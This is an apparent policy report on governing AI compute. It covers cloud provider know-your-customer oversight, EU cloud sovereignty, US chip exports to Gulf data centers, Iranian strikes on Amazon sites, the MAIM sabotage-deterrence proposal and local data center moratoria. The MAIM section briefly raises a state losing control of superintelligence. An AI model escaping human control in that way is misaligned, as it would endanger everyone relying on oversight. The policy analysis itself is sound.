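| Power use and traffic between chips | Whether the work resembles training or inference | What the model is for, or whether the customer is faking the pattern |
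| Traffic in and out of the site | The size and timing of transfers | The contents, if encrypted |
| Correspondence with the customer | What the customer told the staff | Whatever the customer kept quiet |

Chip-hours are the most useful of these for AI oversight. Suppose a customer rents 10,000 H100s for 60 days, or 14.4 million chip-hours. At the rated speed of about 10^15 operations a second, the most those chips could have done is

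14.4 million × 3,600 seconds × 10^15 = 5.2 × 10^25 FLOP

At a more realistic 35% of rated speed, the total is 1.8 × 10^25 operations, still above the EU's threshold of 10^25. The provider can therefore tell a regulator that this customer probably crossed the threshold if it was training a single model.

It is harder to tell whether a customer was training a model at all, but there are clues. A large training run produces weeks of heavy traffic between chips and fairly steady power use. Answering users' questions takes smaller groups of chips that exchange little data with one another, and the load rises and falls with the users' day. A customer could blur the difference by running dummy calculations, but that would waste some of the chips it is paying for.

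A cloud provider controls the ordinary servers it rents out and could often read what is in their memory, but its contracts, privacy law and fear of losing customers usually stop it. Customers can also protect their data with confidential computing, which the H100 chip supports. The chip encrypts data before sending it out, so even the provider can't read it, though it can still count the hours a customer uses.

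A company that runs an AI model sees far more of what its customers do than one that only rents out chips. In November 2025 Anthropic announced that it had caught hackers it linked to the Chinese state using its Claude model to attack about 30 organizations. It traced the activity and banned the accounts over about ten days. It could do this because the hackers' instructions passed through its own systems. If they had run an open-weight model on rented chips, their provider would have seen a small bill but not the instructions.

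### Proposals to make providers part of AI oversight

Janet Egan and Lennart Heim proposed in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023) that the US government should require cloud companies, like banks, to identify customers, keep records and report suspicious activity. The rules would cover anyone who rents enough computing power to develop an advanced model, and the government would adjust the threshold as technology changes so that ordinary customers stay exempt. Egan and Heim see two advantages over restricting chip sales. A provider can limit a customer to an exact amount of computing, and it can suspend access at any time. The Commerce Department's 2024 proposal for customer checks drew on the same idea.

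*Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), by Heim, Egan and six co-authors, goes further and gives providers four roles: securing AI systems, keeping records, verifying what customers do and enforcing the rules.

Security is the role cloud providers already perform. They protect a developer's model and the equipment it runs on from thieves and saboteurs by guarding buildings, vetting staff and keeping customers' systems separate. They can do little if a thief logs in with a developer's stolen password or if the developer publishes the model.

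Record keeping requires verified customer identities, a log of chip-hours and a rule on how long to keep both. Providers largely have this information already, but each provider's records cover only its own machines. A developer could train a model in one cloud, refine it in another and serve it from a third, and none of the companies would notice anything unusual. Linking the records requires a government office that receives all the reports and can match the names in them.

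In the verification role, a provider would check a customer's claims, such as the reported size of a training run. Chip-hours allow a rough check, because a developer that reports 10^24 FLOP after renting enough chips for 5 × 10^25 would need to explain the gap. Checking whether the developer ran the safety evaluations it promised would require looking at the workload, or technical proofs of what the chips computed, which are still at an early stage. Providers may also be reluctant to find discrepancies, because Google and Amazon both invest in Anthropic and supply it, and Microsoft owns a large stake in OpenAI.

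Enforcement needs the least new technology, as the Microsoft cases show, but the most legal care. Microsoft suspended Nayara's service before discussing the law with the EU. A regulator that wanted to use this power against AI developers would have to say who can order a suspension, on what evidence, and how a customer can appeal before its business collapses. It would also have to consider the developer's users, because cutting off the servers that run a popular chatbot would harm everyone who depends on it. That gives both the provider and the regulator a reason to hesitate.

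Cutting off a developer during training mostly just delays it. Developers regularly save copies of an unfinished model, so they lose only the work since the last copy and can resume wherever they find enough chips, though finding them may take months. Switching to another seller can be much easier for a customer that only wants to use a finished model. When OpenAI began blocking direct access from China in July 2024, eligible Chinese businesses could still reach its models through Azure.

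Privacy is a serious objection to these roles, and it grows with each one. A record of who rents a thousand chips reveals little about anyone's private life, but a duty to inspect workloads could expose medical records or a competitor's research to the provider, and to any government that can compel the provider to hand over data. Microsoft's refusal to open the Israeli ministry's files also protects hospitals and dissidents using Azure. *Governing Through the Cloud* tries to avoid the conflict by relying on information that is not confidential, which is enough to measure computation but not to judge what a model can do.

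The biggest gap is that many developers are not cloud customers. OpenAI and Anthropic rent their computing, but Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI mostly use chips that their own companies own. Epoch AI estimates that those three account for about half of the computing at the five leading developers. A law could require them to report their computing, but they would be reporting on themselves, and no outside company could simply switch off their access. The scheme would monitor developers that rent most closely, which would give them another reason to buy their own chips.

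### Europe looks for clouds that nobody else can switch off

Within a week of the report of Khan's disconnection, the Dutch were questioning their reliance on American companies, according to NL Times' *Microsoft's ICC email block triggers Dutch concerns over dependence on U.S. tech* (2025). Microsoft had already promised in April to resist orders to suspend its European cloud operations and to write that promise into its contracts with European governments. The promise obliges Microsoft to challenge such orders in court, but it must still obey if it loses. Milward also told the MPs about Azure Local, a version of the cloud that can run disconnected for a time. That protects a customer better than any contract clause, but it would equally protect a customer that a regulator had good reason to stop.

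On June 3, 2026, the European Commission, which drafts EU laws, proposed going much further. The explanatory text of the European Commission's *Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026) states that three non-European companies control over 70% of Europe's cloud market, and that European providers' share fell from 29% in 2017 to 15% in 2022 and has not recovered. The act aims to triple the EU's data center capacity in five to seven years. It would also rate cloud services for public bodies at four levels of independence, as summarized in Großwald's *European Commission Tables Cloud and AI Development Act, Ring-Fencing Defence Procurement*:

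1. The infrastructure is in the EU.
2. The provider can demonstrate independence from countries outside the EU.
3. The provider meets tests of European ownership, control and staffing.
4. The whole supply chain is transparent and under control, with no interference from outside the EU.

Each member state would assess which of its public services need which level. The first level would not have helped the Israeli ministry, whose storage was already in the Netherlands when Microsoft disabled it. The second and third levels begin to protect against an American order. The fourth would be very hard to meet for AI if it covers processors, since European clouds run mostly on Nvidia chips.

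The act was still a proposal on November 18, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service's *Cloud and AI development act* (2026), which noted that several European stakeholders support it, while critics, mostly from outside the EU, consider it discriminatory. That month, members of the European Parliament were pressing for less dependence on foreign providers, according to Euronews' *EU lawmakers seek to boost Europe's cloud and AI infrastructure* (2026).

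Supporters point to the harm a cutoff could do. In the European Commission's *Commission proposes tech sovereignty package to strengthen Europe's digital autonomy and resilience* (2026), Commission President Ursula von der Leyen said Europe could not risk depending on others for the technologies that keep hospitals running and energy grids stable. Milward put the opposing case to the British MPs: technology is one of America's greatest exports, so Washington has little reason to cut off an ally that buys it. The committee's chair, Liam Byrne, replied that the United States had been threatening to invade Greenland. Milward's argument is a good reason to doubt a general shutdown, which would lose American companies their European customers. It is much less reassuring for a court, an official or a single company that Washington dislikes, because sanctions on one target cost the seller almost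 nothing.

The stronger objections concern price and quality. Techzine found few or no mature European alternatives to the American clouds as a whole, and a public body that switches too early may pay more for worse service. Daily Sabah's *EU unveils tech sovereignty package to advance own AI, cloud capacity* (2026) warned that favoring European firms could further irritate the United States, which still controls the export of the chips that a European AI cloud would need. A customer that moves to a European provider also still depends on American companies for their closed models. It could instead run an open-weight model, which the developer cannot switch off.

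European clouds would shift some of the power to cut off customers from Washington to European governments. European regulators would also gain providers that no foreign law prevents from cooperating, which could help them enforce the AI Act. But the four levels measure who controls a cloud service, so a service could reach the highest level while its customers trained untested models. More independent providers would also give developers more places to go after one refused them. Egan and Heim wanted other countries to adopt matching rules for this reason, since a provider in Frankfurt would have no reason to turn away a customer if it didn't know that a provider in Virginia had done so.

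## American chips in Gulf data centers, and attacks on data centers

While Europe looks for ways to rely less on American technology, the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Saudi Arabia are building huge data centers full of American chips. Both governments negotiated the terms with Washington, so the projects test whether selling a country chips gives the United States more influence over it or less. The sites are also within range of Iranian attack, and Iranian drones damaged several Amazon data centers in the Gulf in March 2026.

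### From a ban to a 5-gigawatt campus

In late 2023 the Biden administration effectively stopped shipments of Nvidia's best chips to both countries because of their close ties with Chinese technology firms. Flagship projects stalled, and Chinese suppliers offered Gulf governments AI systems with few or no limits on their use, according to *Trump's AI thaw*, an analysis from the European Council on Foreign Relations.

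President Trump reversed the policy on a visit to the Gulf in May 2025. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) announced a ten-square-mile campus in Abu Dhabi with 5 gigawatts of data center capacity. G42, an Emirati AI company, would build it and run it with American partners. The computing power was reserved for the largest American cloud companies and other approved providers, and the two governments promised to strengthen checks on customers. Reuters reported that month that a preliminary agreement would let the UAE import 500,000 advanced Nvidia chips a year, a fifth of them for G42.

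In return, the UAE agreed to cut its AI ties with China and to invest in the American data centers of Stargate, a venture of OpenAI, Oracle and the Japanese investor SoftBank, according to *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026), a Reuters story in The Straits Times. Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed al Nahyan, the president's brother and national security adviser, controls G42, so the company is hard to separate from the state. Saudi Arabia set up its own state-backed AI company, Humain, in the same month.

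Most of the planned capacity has not been built. Telecompaper's *G42 reaches key construction milestones at UAE-US AI campus* reported that builders had finished two buildings for the first 200 megawatts and that engineers were commissioning them. *Al-Eqtisadiah*, a Saudi business daily, reported in September 2026 that Humain planned more than 6 gigawatts and considered itself on schedule.

| Project | Announced plan | Progress by late 2026 |
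|---|---|---|
| UAE–US AI Campus, Abu Dhabi | 5,000 MW, of which 1,000 MW is a $30 billion site called Stargate UAE | Buildings for 200 MW finished, not yet in full service |
| Humain, Saudi Arabia | More than 6,000 MW | AMD chips serving customers; up to 84 MW of Nvidia chips planned from the end of 2026 |

The AMD systems went live in August, according to TradeArabia's *AMD, Cisco and HUMAIN expand Saudi AI infrastructure* (2026). Humain estimates that the 84 megawatts will hold about 27,000 Nvidia chips, according to EconoTimes' *HUMAIN Plans Up to 84 Megawatts of AI Capacity With NVIDIA* (2026). That is roughly 3 kilowatts a chip, while a current Nvidia server uses about 2 kilowatts a chip, excluding cooling. At those rates, Abu Dhabi's first 200 megawatts would hold 65,000 to 100,000 chips, and the full campus would hold 1.6 to 2.5 million. At full size, the campus could use as much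 electricity as a quarter of the UAE's present demand, according to Zanon's *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (2026).

Humain is connecting power well before it has the chips to use it. In November 2026 a Saudi state fund agreed to lend it up to $667 million, according to Arab News' *Humain, Infra sign $667m financing deals to expand Saudi AI infrastructure* (2026). Nexithon Technologies' *Saudi Arabia Finances the Grid Before the GPUs* (2026) breaks the sum down into $293 million for chips that need about 25 megawatts and $373 million for substations and power lines that could supply a gigawatt. The substations could also power Chinese chips, if Huawei had enough to sell.

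### The licences and their conditions

Washington licensed the first large chip shipments to G42 and Humain on November 19, 2025 (Pietsch, 2025, *Nvidia Chip Sales to G42, Humain Approved by Commerce Department*). Each company could buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s, one of Nvidia's most advanced chips at the time (U.S. Department of Commerce, *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports*). Running 35,000 GB300s would take 70 to 110 megawatts, so G42's licence covered perhaps half of what the first two buildings can hold.

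Both companies had to meet "rigorous security and reporting requirements", and BIS was to monitor compliance. The statement gave no details, so outsiders can't tell whether the companies must report who uses the chips, or only that the chips are still in the building, which was the question investigators struggled with at Megaspeed.

In July 2026 BIS loosened its chip export controls much further for the UAE. The Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026) lets Emirati government agencies, G42 and its cloud subsidiary Core42 receive advanced AI chips without a licence. The exemption for government agencies doesn't cover state-owned corporations, and most other Emirati buyers still need licences. Global Sanctions' *US eases UAE export controls* (2026) lists eight American companies that are also exempt: Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI,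 Oracle and X.AI.

G42 and Core42 keep their status only until April 6, 2027, unless they become "U.S. companies" or BIS approves a new application. Becoming U.S. companies would give Washington much broader authority over them than it has over foreign owners of American chips, though how much broader would depend on what counts as becoming American. For example, a Delaware holding company would change little if the same people in Abu Dhabi kept making the decisions.

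The exemption also does not override restrictions based on who will use a chip or for what, so G42 would apparently still need a licence under the November 2026 rule to rent a large number of chips to a Chinese company. BIS keeps an export control officer in the UAE, which it does not do in most countries, but the officer covers every kind of controlled product.

### Who controls the chips once they are running

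Abu Dhabi has physical control of the data centers, so the US government could not remove the chips. Abu Dhabi could cut the power, send in police or order the staff to keep the machines running against their employer's wishes.

The quickest way for the United States to cut off AI services in a Gulf data center is through an American operator. If OpenAI runs its models on servers that Oracle manages, either company can stop the service within minutes, as Microsoft did to the Israeli defense ministry, and Washington can order them to do so. The UAE would lose ChatGPT but keep the working chips, and could probably be running an open-weight model on them within days. American companies have even less control where G42 runs the servers itself, because none of them holds the passwords.

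The US government's own options work more slowly. It can deny new chips, and it can blacklist the owner, which makes spare parts, repairs and new software hard to get. The installed chips would keep running on the software they already have. If 5% of them failed each year and nobody replaced them, 86% would still work after three years. The owner would lose more from being unable to expand. Epoch AI estimates that the capacity of the largest site doubles every seven months. At that rate, a campus that matched the largest site and then stopped expanding would have an eighth of its capacity after 21 months. Falling that far behind is a serious threat to a country that wants to become an AI power, but cutting off supplies would not stop a particular misuse the following week.

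Washington's leverage over the UAE depends on who runs the servers and how much the UAE still wants to buy. The July rule weakened Washington's position on both, by letting G42 buy chips for itself and by removing the licence review that could have blocked the next shipment. The April 2027 deadline restores some of that leverage for a few months. BIS could also change the rule again, although each reversal makes American supply look less dependable to other buyers.

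### Binding the Gulf to American rules, or giving away an advantage

Supporters of selling American chips to the Gulf argue that refusing to sell them in 2023 stalled projects there and gave Chinese suppliers an opening. They also argue that a government whose hospitals and ministries run on Nvidia chips and American clouds has a lot to lose by breaking its promises, and that the revenue pays for the next generation of American chips. The Center on Global Energy Policy at Columbia University calls this a gamble that the income and innovation will outweigh a greater risk of leaks to American adversaries, and is not sure whether selling or withholding chips is right.

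Critics doubt that the UAE is bound very tightly. Lawfare's *How Washington Could Leverage Its Gulf AI Deals* notes that officials worry about placing so much computing power in states with ambivalent ties to the United States, and that the quantities far exceed what the Biden administration's quotas would have allowed. RUSI, a British defense institute, warns in *Silicon Sandstorms* that Gulf monarchies could use the chips for surveillance, repression or military purposes. The July rule gives grounds for that concern, since its definition of government agencies includes the defense ministry and the armed forces.

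American companies may also become dependent on the Gulf. *Don't Offshore American AI to the Middle East* (Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy, 2025) compares this dependence to America's past reliance on the region's oil. The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026) reported that 50 of the 84 megawatts in Humain's plan will serve an unnamed American customer. Once an American company trains or serves its models in Riyadh, the Saudi government gains leverage over it.

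The exemption also raised questions about motives. BIS said in the rule that it would favorably review applications for chips involving MGX, an Emirati state-backed investment firm. MGX had used a digital currency from World Liberty Financial, a company affiliated with the Trump family, to invest $2 billion in the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, and Senator Elizabeth Warren called for the commerce secretary to testify (*Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX*, 2026). BIS attributed the rule to the UAE's status as a major defense partner and its support for American operations in the war with Iran (*Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE*, 2026). Leber, Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy found it unclear what the United States had received in return (*The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline*, 2026).

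That criticism is persuasive about leverage. A seller has the most influence before the buyer has the goods, and Washington gave up much of its say over future deliveries in exchange for commitments that the UAE had mostly made a year earlier. Neither side in this argument says much about the safety of the models. The published conditions concern theft, diversion and Chinese customers, so G42 could comply with all of them while its approved customers trained untested models.

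### Amazon's data centers in the Iran war

The war began in February 2026. Iran answered American and Israeli airstrikes by firing missiles and drones at Gulf neighbors that host American forces, and in March the attacks damaged two Amazon data centers in the UAE and one in Bahrain.

These belonged to ordinary cloud regions, which Amazon designs to survive the loss of a building. Each region has several "availability zones", groups of data centers far enough apart that a fire or power cut in one shouldn't affect the others. A customer who keeps copies in two zones can lose either one and still have the data. The design assumes that accidents strike one place at a time, but an attacker can hit several. CircleID's *AWS Says Iran Strikes Caused Permanent Customer Data Loss* makes this point about the backups.

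On September 15, about six months after the strikes, Amazon wrote on its outage page that it was "unable to restore access to the resources and data hosted exclusively in" one of its three Emirati zones, as quoted in Haranas (2026), *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*. The Bahrain region was effectively offline, with damage in more than one zone. Amazon had told customers to move their work to other regions, according to Hindustan Times' *Amazon's AWS unable to restore Bahrain cloud facility, one UAE data zone* (2026). Customers with copies elsewhere could do so, but data stored only in the wrecked Emirati zone was lost.

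A few drones shut a cloud region for at least half a year and permanently destroyed some data. But customers' work continued where it could be moved. A model developer is among the easiest customers to move, because a finished model is a file that fits on one drive. Laws that require data to stay inside a country make moving harder for banks and ministries.

### Building for the next attack

In April Iran's armed forces released a video that named Stargate UAE as a potential target and showed its construction site on a map. The location had not been public. Two people familiar with the matter confirmed to Reuters that the site is near Al Dhafra Air Base, on the outskirts of Abu Dhabi. The base hosts American troops and came under attack during the war.

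The Emirati government has since been revising its plans, according to Reuters' sources. Work on the first phase continues with some added protection, but the rest of the 5 gigawatts will probably be spread among several sites across the country. Officials are considering interceptors, jamming equipment, blast-resistant concrete and backup cooling. They may put some buildings underground, and the most sensitive ones inside mountains in the north and northeast. G42 said work was progressing as planned and that it keeps the project's details under review. Reuters could not establish what the changes would cost or how close the government was to a decision.

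A large training run needs its chips close together, so spreading chips across smaller sites suits a business that sells AI services better than one that trains the largest models. The war has not reduced the announced totals. Saudi Arabia is also going ahead, and *Al-Eqtisadiah* reported that Humain was seeking an initial $2.5 billion from investors.

### Sabotage as a deterrent

Iran attacked data centers in a war that was not about AI. States could also use the threat of such attacks to govern AI, according to *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. The paper argues that rivals could deter one another in this way from racing to build superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. It calls the arrangement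 Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

Hendrycks and his co-authors argue that a state that built superintelligence alone might use it to dominate every other state, or might lose control of it. Rivals would see either outcome as a threat to their survival and would want to stop the project. They could do so without suffering unacceptable harm, because AI projects are fairly easy to sabotage. A state considering a race would foresee this and hold back. The paper describes a ladder of actions that begins with spying and covert tampering, continues with cyberattacks on power plants or cooling systems, and ends with physical strikes on data centers. Hendrycks and his co-authors think the great powers are already in this position, whether or not anyone has announced it.

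Nuclear deterrence threatens punishment after an attack, whereas sabotage is meant to stop a rival from succeeding. It would have to come first, because afterwards it might be too late. Its success therefore depends on timing and on whether the damage lasts.

Finding data centers is much easier than knowing what is happening inside them. Epoch AI has located many from public evidence, intelligence agencies have far more information, and Iran found Stargate UAE. But a large site runs many jobs at once, and the dangerous step might be a new algorithm that needs no new building. The political scientist Jason Ross Arnold makes this objection in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025). If AI systems took over AI research and made it ten times faster, month-old intelligence would miss what used to be ten months of progress. A rival might attack too late, or attack a project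 that wasn't dangerous.

The effect of a strike depends on how much of the project's computing it destroys. If the work can move to the surviving chips, then

time still needed = original time remaining ÷ (1 − share of computing destroyed)

If a project is six months from success, destroying half of its chips would delay success until a year from now, and destroying 90% would delay it until five years from now. The formula may overstate the delay, because a government that thought its survival was at stake could take over chips from other companies. But an attacker might cause a longer delay by targeting electrical equipment, since a site cannot run without power and large transformers can take years to replace.

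Covert sabotage is less likely to start a war, but its record is mixed. Stuxnet, a computer worm discovered in 2010, wrecked about a thousand of Iran's uranium centrifuges. By most estimates it delayed the program by a year or two at most, and Iran went on to install many more centrifuges. Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney, AI policy researchers, conclude in *Mutual Sabotage of AI Probably Won't Work* (2025) that sabotage lacks what made nuclear deterrence stable, because the trigger would be hard to see and the damage uncertain. A leader who expects sabotage to cause a delay of only a few months may decide to race anyway.

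Escalation is the most serious problem. A Chinese missile hitting a data center in Texas would be an attack on a nuclear power's home territory, and the American president would have to decide on a response within hours. The threat is credible only if Beijing would accept the risk of escalation, which it might do if it believed the alternative was permanent subjugation. It is far from clear that ambiguous intelligence would convince it of this. Iran's strikes are weak evidence either way, since the countries were already at war and none of the damaged sites was on American soil.

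Hendrycks and his colleague Adam Khoja answered critics in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025). They argue that deterrence has never required perfect information or a sharply drawn line, that Cold War governments lived with plenty of ambiguity about both, and that the alternatives are worse. This is a fair reply to the demand for certainty, but Cold War ambiguity concerned when a state would retaliate for an attack. Ambiguity about whether a rival is six months from superintelligence could prompt an attack, making a crisis more likely.

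In *Refining MAIM* (2025), David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute suggests improving MAIM by having states draw the line earlier, at something easier to observe than the moment AI begins to improve itself. The line could be a limit on computing power, but states would then need a way to check it, which is close to a treaty with inspections.

Hendrycks and his co-authors also assume that data centers remain exposed, but the UAE, the first country to suffer attacks on them, responded by planning to scatter and bury the next ones. A great power that expected sabotage would have even more reason to do so, and its rivals would find underground sites harder to watch and to hit. Hendrycks and his co-authors also advise building large data centers far from cities, so that a strike would kill few people and be less likely to start a wider war. But Stargate UAE is near an American-manned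 air base on the edge of a capital, where commanders would have minutes to guess whether an incoming missile was meant for the chips or the troops.

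## Local votes, permits and power: deciding where data centers go

The UAE's rulers can order a data center moved into a mountain, but an American developer has to win over a county board, environmental regulators and a power company. Local residents can often object or vote, and in 2026 many did. Most were worried about electricity bills, water or noise, and few were trying to make AI safer, but their decisions affect where AI hardware goes and how soon it starts running.

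### The approvals and what they make public

A data center needs land whose zoning allows one. Some districts allow data centers "by right", which Loudoun County, Virginia, explains means that staff check the plans against the ordinance and must approve any that comply, without review by the elected board. If the ordinance requires a special exception instead, the planning commission and the board both hold public hearings, and the board can refuse. Loudoun's board switched from by-right approval to special exceptions in March 2025 by 7 votes to 2, according to the law firm McGuireWoods' alert *Loudoun County Eliminates By-Right Use for Data Centers, Increasing Development Hurdles*.

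At a hearing, residents can see a proposed data center's size, noise study and substation plans, and question the applicant. But they may not learn who will use the data center, because the applicant is often a shell company and officials sometimes sign nondisclosure agreements about who is behind it. Some state bills would ban or limit those agreements, according to Tech Policy Press' *Data Center Discontent Drives State Legislation Surge*.

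Air permits cover the diesel generators that keep a site running in a blackout and the gas turbines at sites that make their own power. The application lists the engines, so it is one of the best public clues to a site's size, though it doesn't show what the servers will compute. Suppose it lists 60 generators of 3 megawatts each, or 180 megawatts. If a sixth are spares, the site can draw about 150 megawatts. Cooling and other overhead might take a fifth of that, leaving 120 megawatts for servers, enough for about 94,000 H100s.

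Some operators install generators before they get permits. In Memphis, SpaceXAI, then called xAI, ran gas turbines at Colossus 1 for about a year before the county health department permitted 15 of them in July 2025. For Colossus 2, it put turbines across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi, under a different regulator.

A site that takes water from a river or aquifer usually needs a state permit that sets the volume. Many sites buy city water instead, and the amount they use can stay secret. The Dalles, a small city in Oregon, went to court to keep a newspaper from learning how much water Google's data centers used. The city gave up in December 2022, and the records showed that Google had used more than a quarter of the city's water in 2021.

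The power company has to study whether its lines and substations can carry the load. Connection requests are mostly confidential, but a June 2025 Texas law, SB 6, requires customers of 75 megawatts or more to disclose whether they have made similar requests elsewhere in the state. It also lets the grid operator cut power to large new users in an emergency. This gives Texas a way to shut off new AI data centers, though lawmakers created it to prevent blackouts. MultiState, a firm that tracks state legislation, counted 27 states advancing bills that would make data centers pay their energy costs and report their usage.

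### Forty-one measures in ten states

CNBC counted 41 local ballot measures on data centers in 10 states on November 3, 2026, according to Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). Fortune counted 45, as quoted in Political Wire's *One Town in America Voted in Favor of Data Centers* (2026), but in both counts the industry won only one.

The measures varied widely in force. Redbud Consulting's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026) lists bans, limits on megawatts, referendums on rezoning a site, requirements for voter approval, and advisory questions that bind nobody. Ohio had 21 measures. Trapnell's *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (2026) reports that Granville, Hubbard, Urbana, Upper Sandusky and Piqua banned data centers outright, while Conneaut, Defiance, Oregon and Sunbury banned those using more than 25 megawatts. Illinois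 had seven measures, and voters opposed data centers in all of them.

The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, a town of about 940 people near Fargo, though its vote was less of an endorsement than the headlines suggested. The measure on the ballot would have required large industrial projects to undergo an independent technical review and a public hearing, and required the city to justify any approval in writing. Voters rejected it by 325 to 105 (Greenwood, *North Dakota town bucks trend by voting in favor of data centers*, 2026). It would not have affected the multibillion-dollar data center that Applied Digital is building there, on 320 acres the city rezoned in 2025. The mayor, who opposed the measure, disputed that the vote was a simple referendum on data centers. The measure's supporters blamed its defeat on a campaign against it (Minot Daily News, *Residents challenge narrative behind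 data center vote*, 2026).

### Pauses by counties and states

Loudoun County, Virginia, has about 245 data centers built or under construction, which bring in about $1 billion in tax revenue. On July 22, 2026, its board told staff to study a pause. The county attorney, Leo Rogers, warned that state law allows moratoria only in narrow circumstances, such as a water crisis, and that a pause probably couldn't apply to projects that staff approve without a board vote, according to the law firm Venable's summary, *Data Center Moratoria Spread Across the DMV* (2026).

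In September the Loudoun County board considered 23 unbuilt projects that it had exempted from the 2025 rules. Two supervisors wanted to require hearings for them. The board postponed the vote because it feared lawsuits, FOX 5 DC reported in *Vote delayed on proposal to halt Loudoun County data center projects*.

On November 17, the board voted 7 to 1, with one abstention, to stop processing for 12 months any data center applications that need its approval, according to EcoPortal's *Loudoun County en Virginia frena durante un año la aprobación de nuevos* (2026). Yurrita (2026), in *Loudoun County leaders approve 10-month pause on data center applications*, reported the period as 10 months on the night of the vote. The pause also covers substations, though the board may make exceptions for grid reliability. If Rogers is right about its reach, the pause does not affect the exempted projects.

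The industry's trade group, the Data Center Coalition, said the pause could reduce jobs and investment and lead to litigation. Some operators had already changed their plans. In October, Amazon dropped a proposal to build data centers on a former university campus in Loudoun after residents and officials fought it (Alnwick 2026, *Amazon drops plans for data centers on former George Washington University campus*). Neighboring Prince William County had turned down a 2,000-acre data center campus in July (Kraft, *Prince William Co. supervisors deny 2,000-acre Dulles South data center plans*). In September, its board voted unanimously to end by-right approvals for data centers (Lewis, *Prince William County board unanimously votes to end automatic data center approvals*).

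Maryland gives its counties more freedom. S&P Global (2026) reported that Montgomery County had adopted an 18-month moratorium on data centers of 25 megawatts or more. Prince George's County adopted a two-year moratorium.

State governments have taken several approaches:

| State | Measure | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Maine | No permits for data centers over 20 MW until November 2027 | Governor vetoed it on April 24, 2026 |
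| New York | Statewide moratorium | In place by August 2026, the first in the country |
| Texas | No new data center grid connections until the state completes an audit | Ordered by the governor in 2026 |
| Pennsylvania | Local approval before state permits; developers pay for their own energy infrastructure | Ordered by the governor on August 18, 2026 |

Maine's governor, Janet Mills, vetoed a statewide moratorium on data centers, objecting that it had no exemption for one planned at a former mill in Jay. The bill's supporters were well short of the two-thirds majority they needed to override her, according to Bloomberg Government's *Maine Governor Mills Vetoes Statewide Data Center Moratorium* (2026). She did sign a separate law that bars data centers from some business incentives. A white paper, McGuireWoods (2026), covers the Texas and Pennsylvania orders. The Texas order may matter most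 because it stops grid connections, and a developer can't avoid that by moving to a friendlier county in the state.

President Trump's executive orders speed up federal permits and environmental reviews for data centers, but MultiState notes that they do not override state power over land use and utilities.

### What residents object to

Polls show that opposition reaches well beyond the places that voted. A Bowling Green State University poll in October found that 71% of Ohioans favored a temporary ban on new data centers. Nationally, about 70% oppose building AI data centers in their own communities, according to polls cited in McGuireWoods' *State and Federal Legislative Wave Reshaping Data Center Industry* (2026). Sherrod Brown, a Democrat, won Ohio's Senate race after calling his Republican opponent "the face of data centers."

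Voters' reasons for opposing data centers are mostly local. Trapnell lists electricity and water use, noise from cooling systems and generators, and the amount of land used, weighed against jobs, investment and property tax. Mahoney (2026), in *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*, emphasizes utility costs and pollution, and links the votes to years of campaigning by Black environmental organizers. Betz (2026), in *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message*, adds a desire for local control and worries about what AI will do to the economy. None of these accounts gives the behavior of AI models as a main reason.

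A developer can therefore answer most of the objections without changing anything about the AI, by paying for its own power lines, cooling its servers with recycled water and building a wall to reduce the noise. Pennsylvania's order calls for similar measures.

### Singapore and Dublin

Singapore and Ireland restricted data centers years before American counties did. Singapore stopped approving new ones in 2019. Data centers used about 7% of its electricity by 2020, and the country has little land and almost no renewable power. In 2022 it replaced the pause with a competition in which applicants had to meet strict limits on energy waste and show what they would contribute to the economy. In July 2023 the government divided about 80 megawatts among four winners: Microsoft, Equinix, the Chinese operator GDS, and a partnership of AirTrunk and ByteDance. It opened a second round for at least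 200 megawatts in December 2025.

Operators didn't wait for the competition before turning to Johor, the Malaysian state across a narrow strait from Singapore. Johor had about 10 megawatts of data center capacity in 2021. By 2024 it had more than 1,300 megawatts, counting sites under construction and planned, according to the research firm DC Byte. Cheap land and power would have drawn some of this anyway, but the timing and the short distance make it hard to doubt that Singapore's pause helped. Singapore solved a problem with its power grid, but some of the computing moved to Malaysia, where Chinese companies rented American chips and Megaspeed installed its servers.

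Ireland has limited new data centers through access to its electricity grid rather than through zoning. In November 2021 the energy regulator told grid companies to weigh each data center's location and its ability to generate its own power or cut its demand before connecting it. The national grid operator, EirGrid, then said it expected to connect no more data centers around Dublin until 2028. Data centers' share of the country's metered electricity still rose from 14% in 2021 to 22% in 2024, because those with existing contracts kept using more of the power they had contracted for. Some developers applied to connect to the gas network and generate their own electricity, and Amazon and Microsoft reportedly paused about €2 billion of projects. In December 2025 the regulator replaced the case-by-case approach with a rule that new data centers must provide generation or storage to match their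 demand.

The Singapore and Dublin cases suggest that a limit on new sites takes years to affect the amount of computing already under way. Data centers could move from Singapore to Johor, which was close enough to serve Singapore's customers with almost no delay. Dublin had no similar location nearby, so some companies tried to stay and supply their own power.

### Whether refusals reduce the total

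Opponents argue that moratoria only push projects to neighboring areas. Critics of Maine's bill made that argument, according to JURIST's *Maine passes first moratorium on large data centers in US* (2026). Supporters of local action usually cite the value of projects blocked or delayed, which McGuireWoods estimates at $64 billion as of August 2026. That figure is probably out of date, because the same total appeared in a 2025 report from Data Center Watch, which tracks local opposition. In that report, $46 billion of the total was only delayed.

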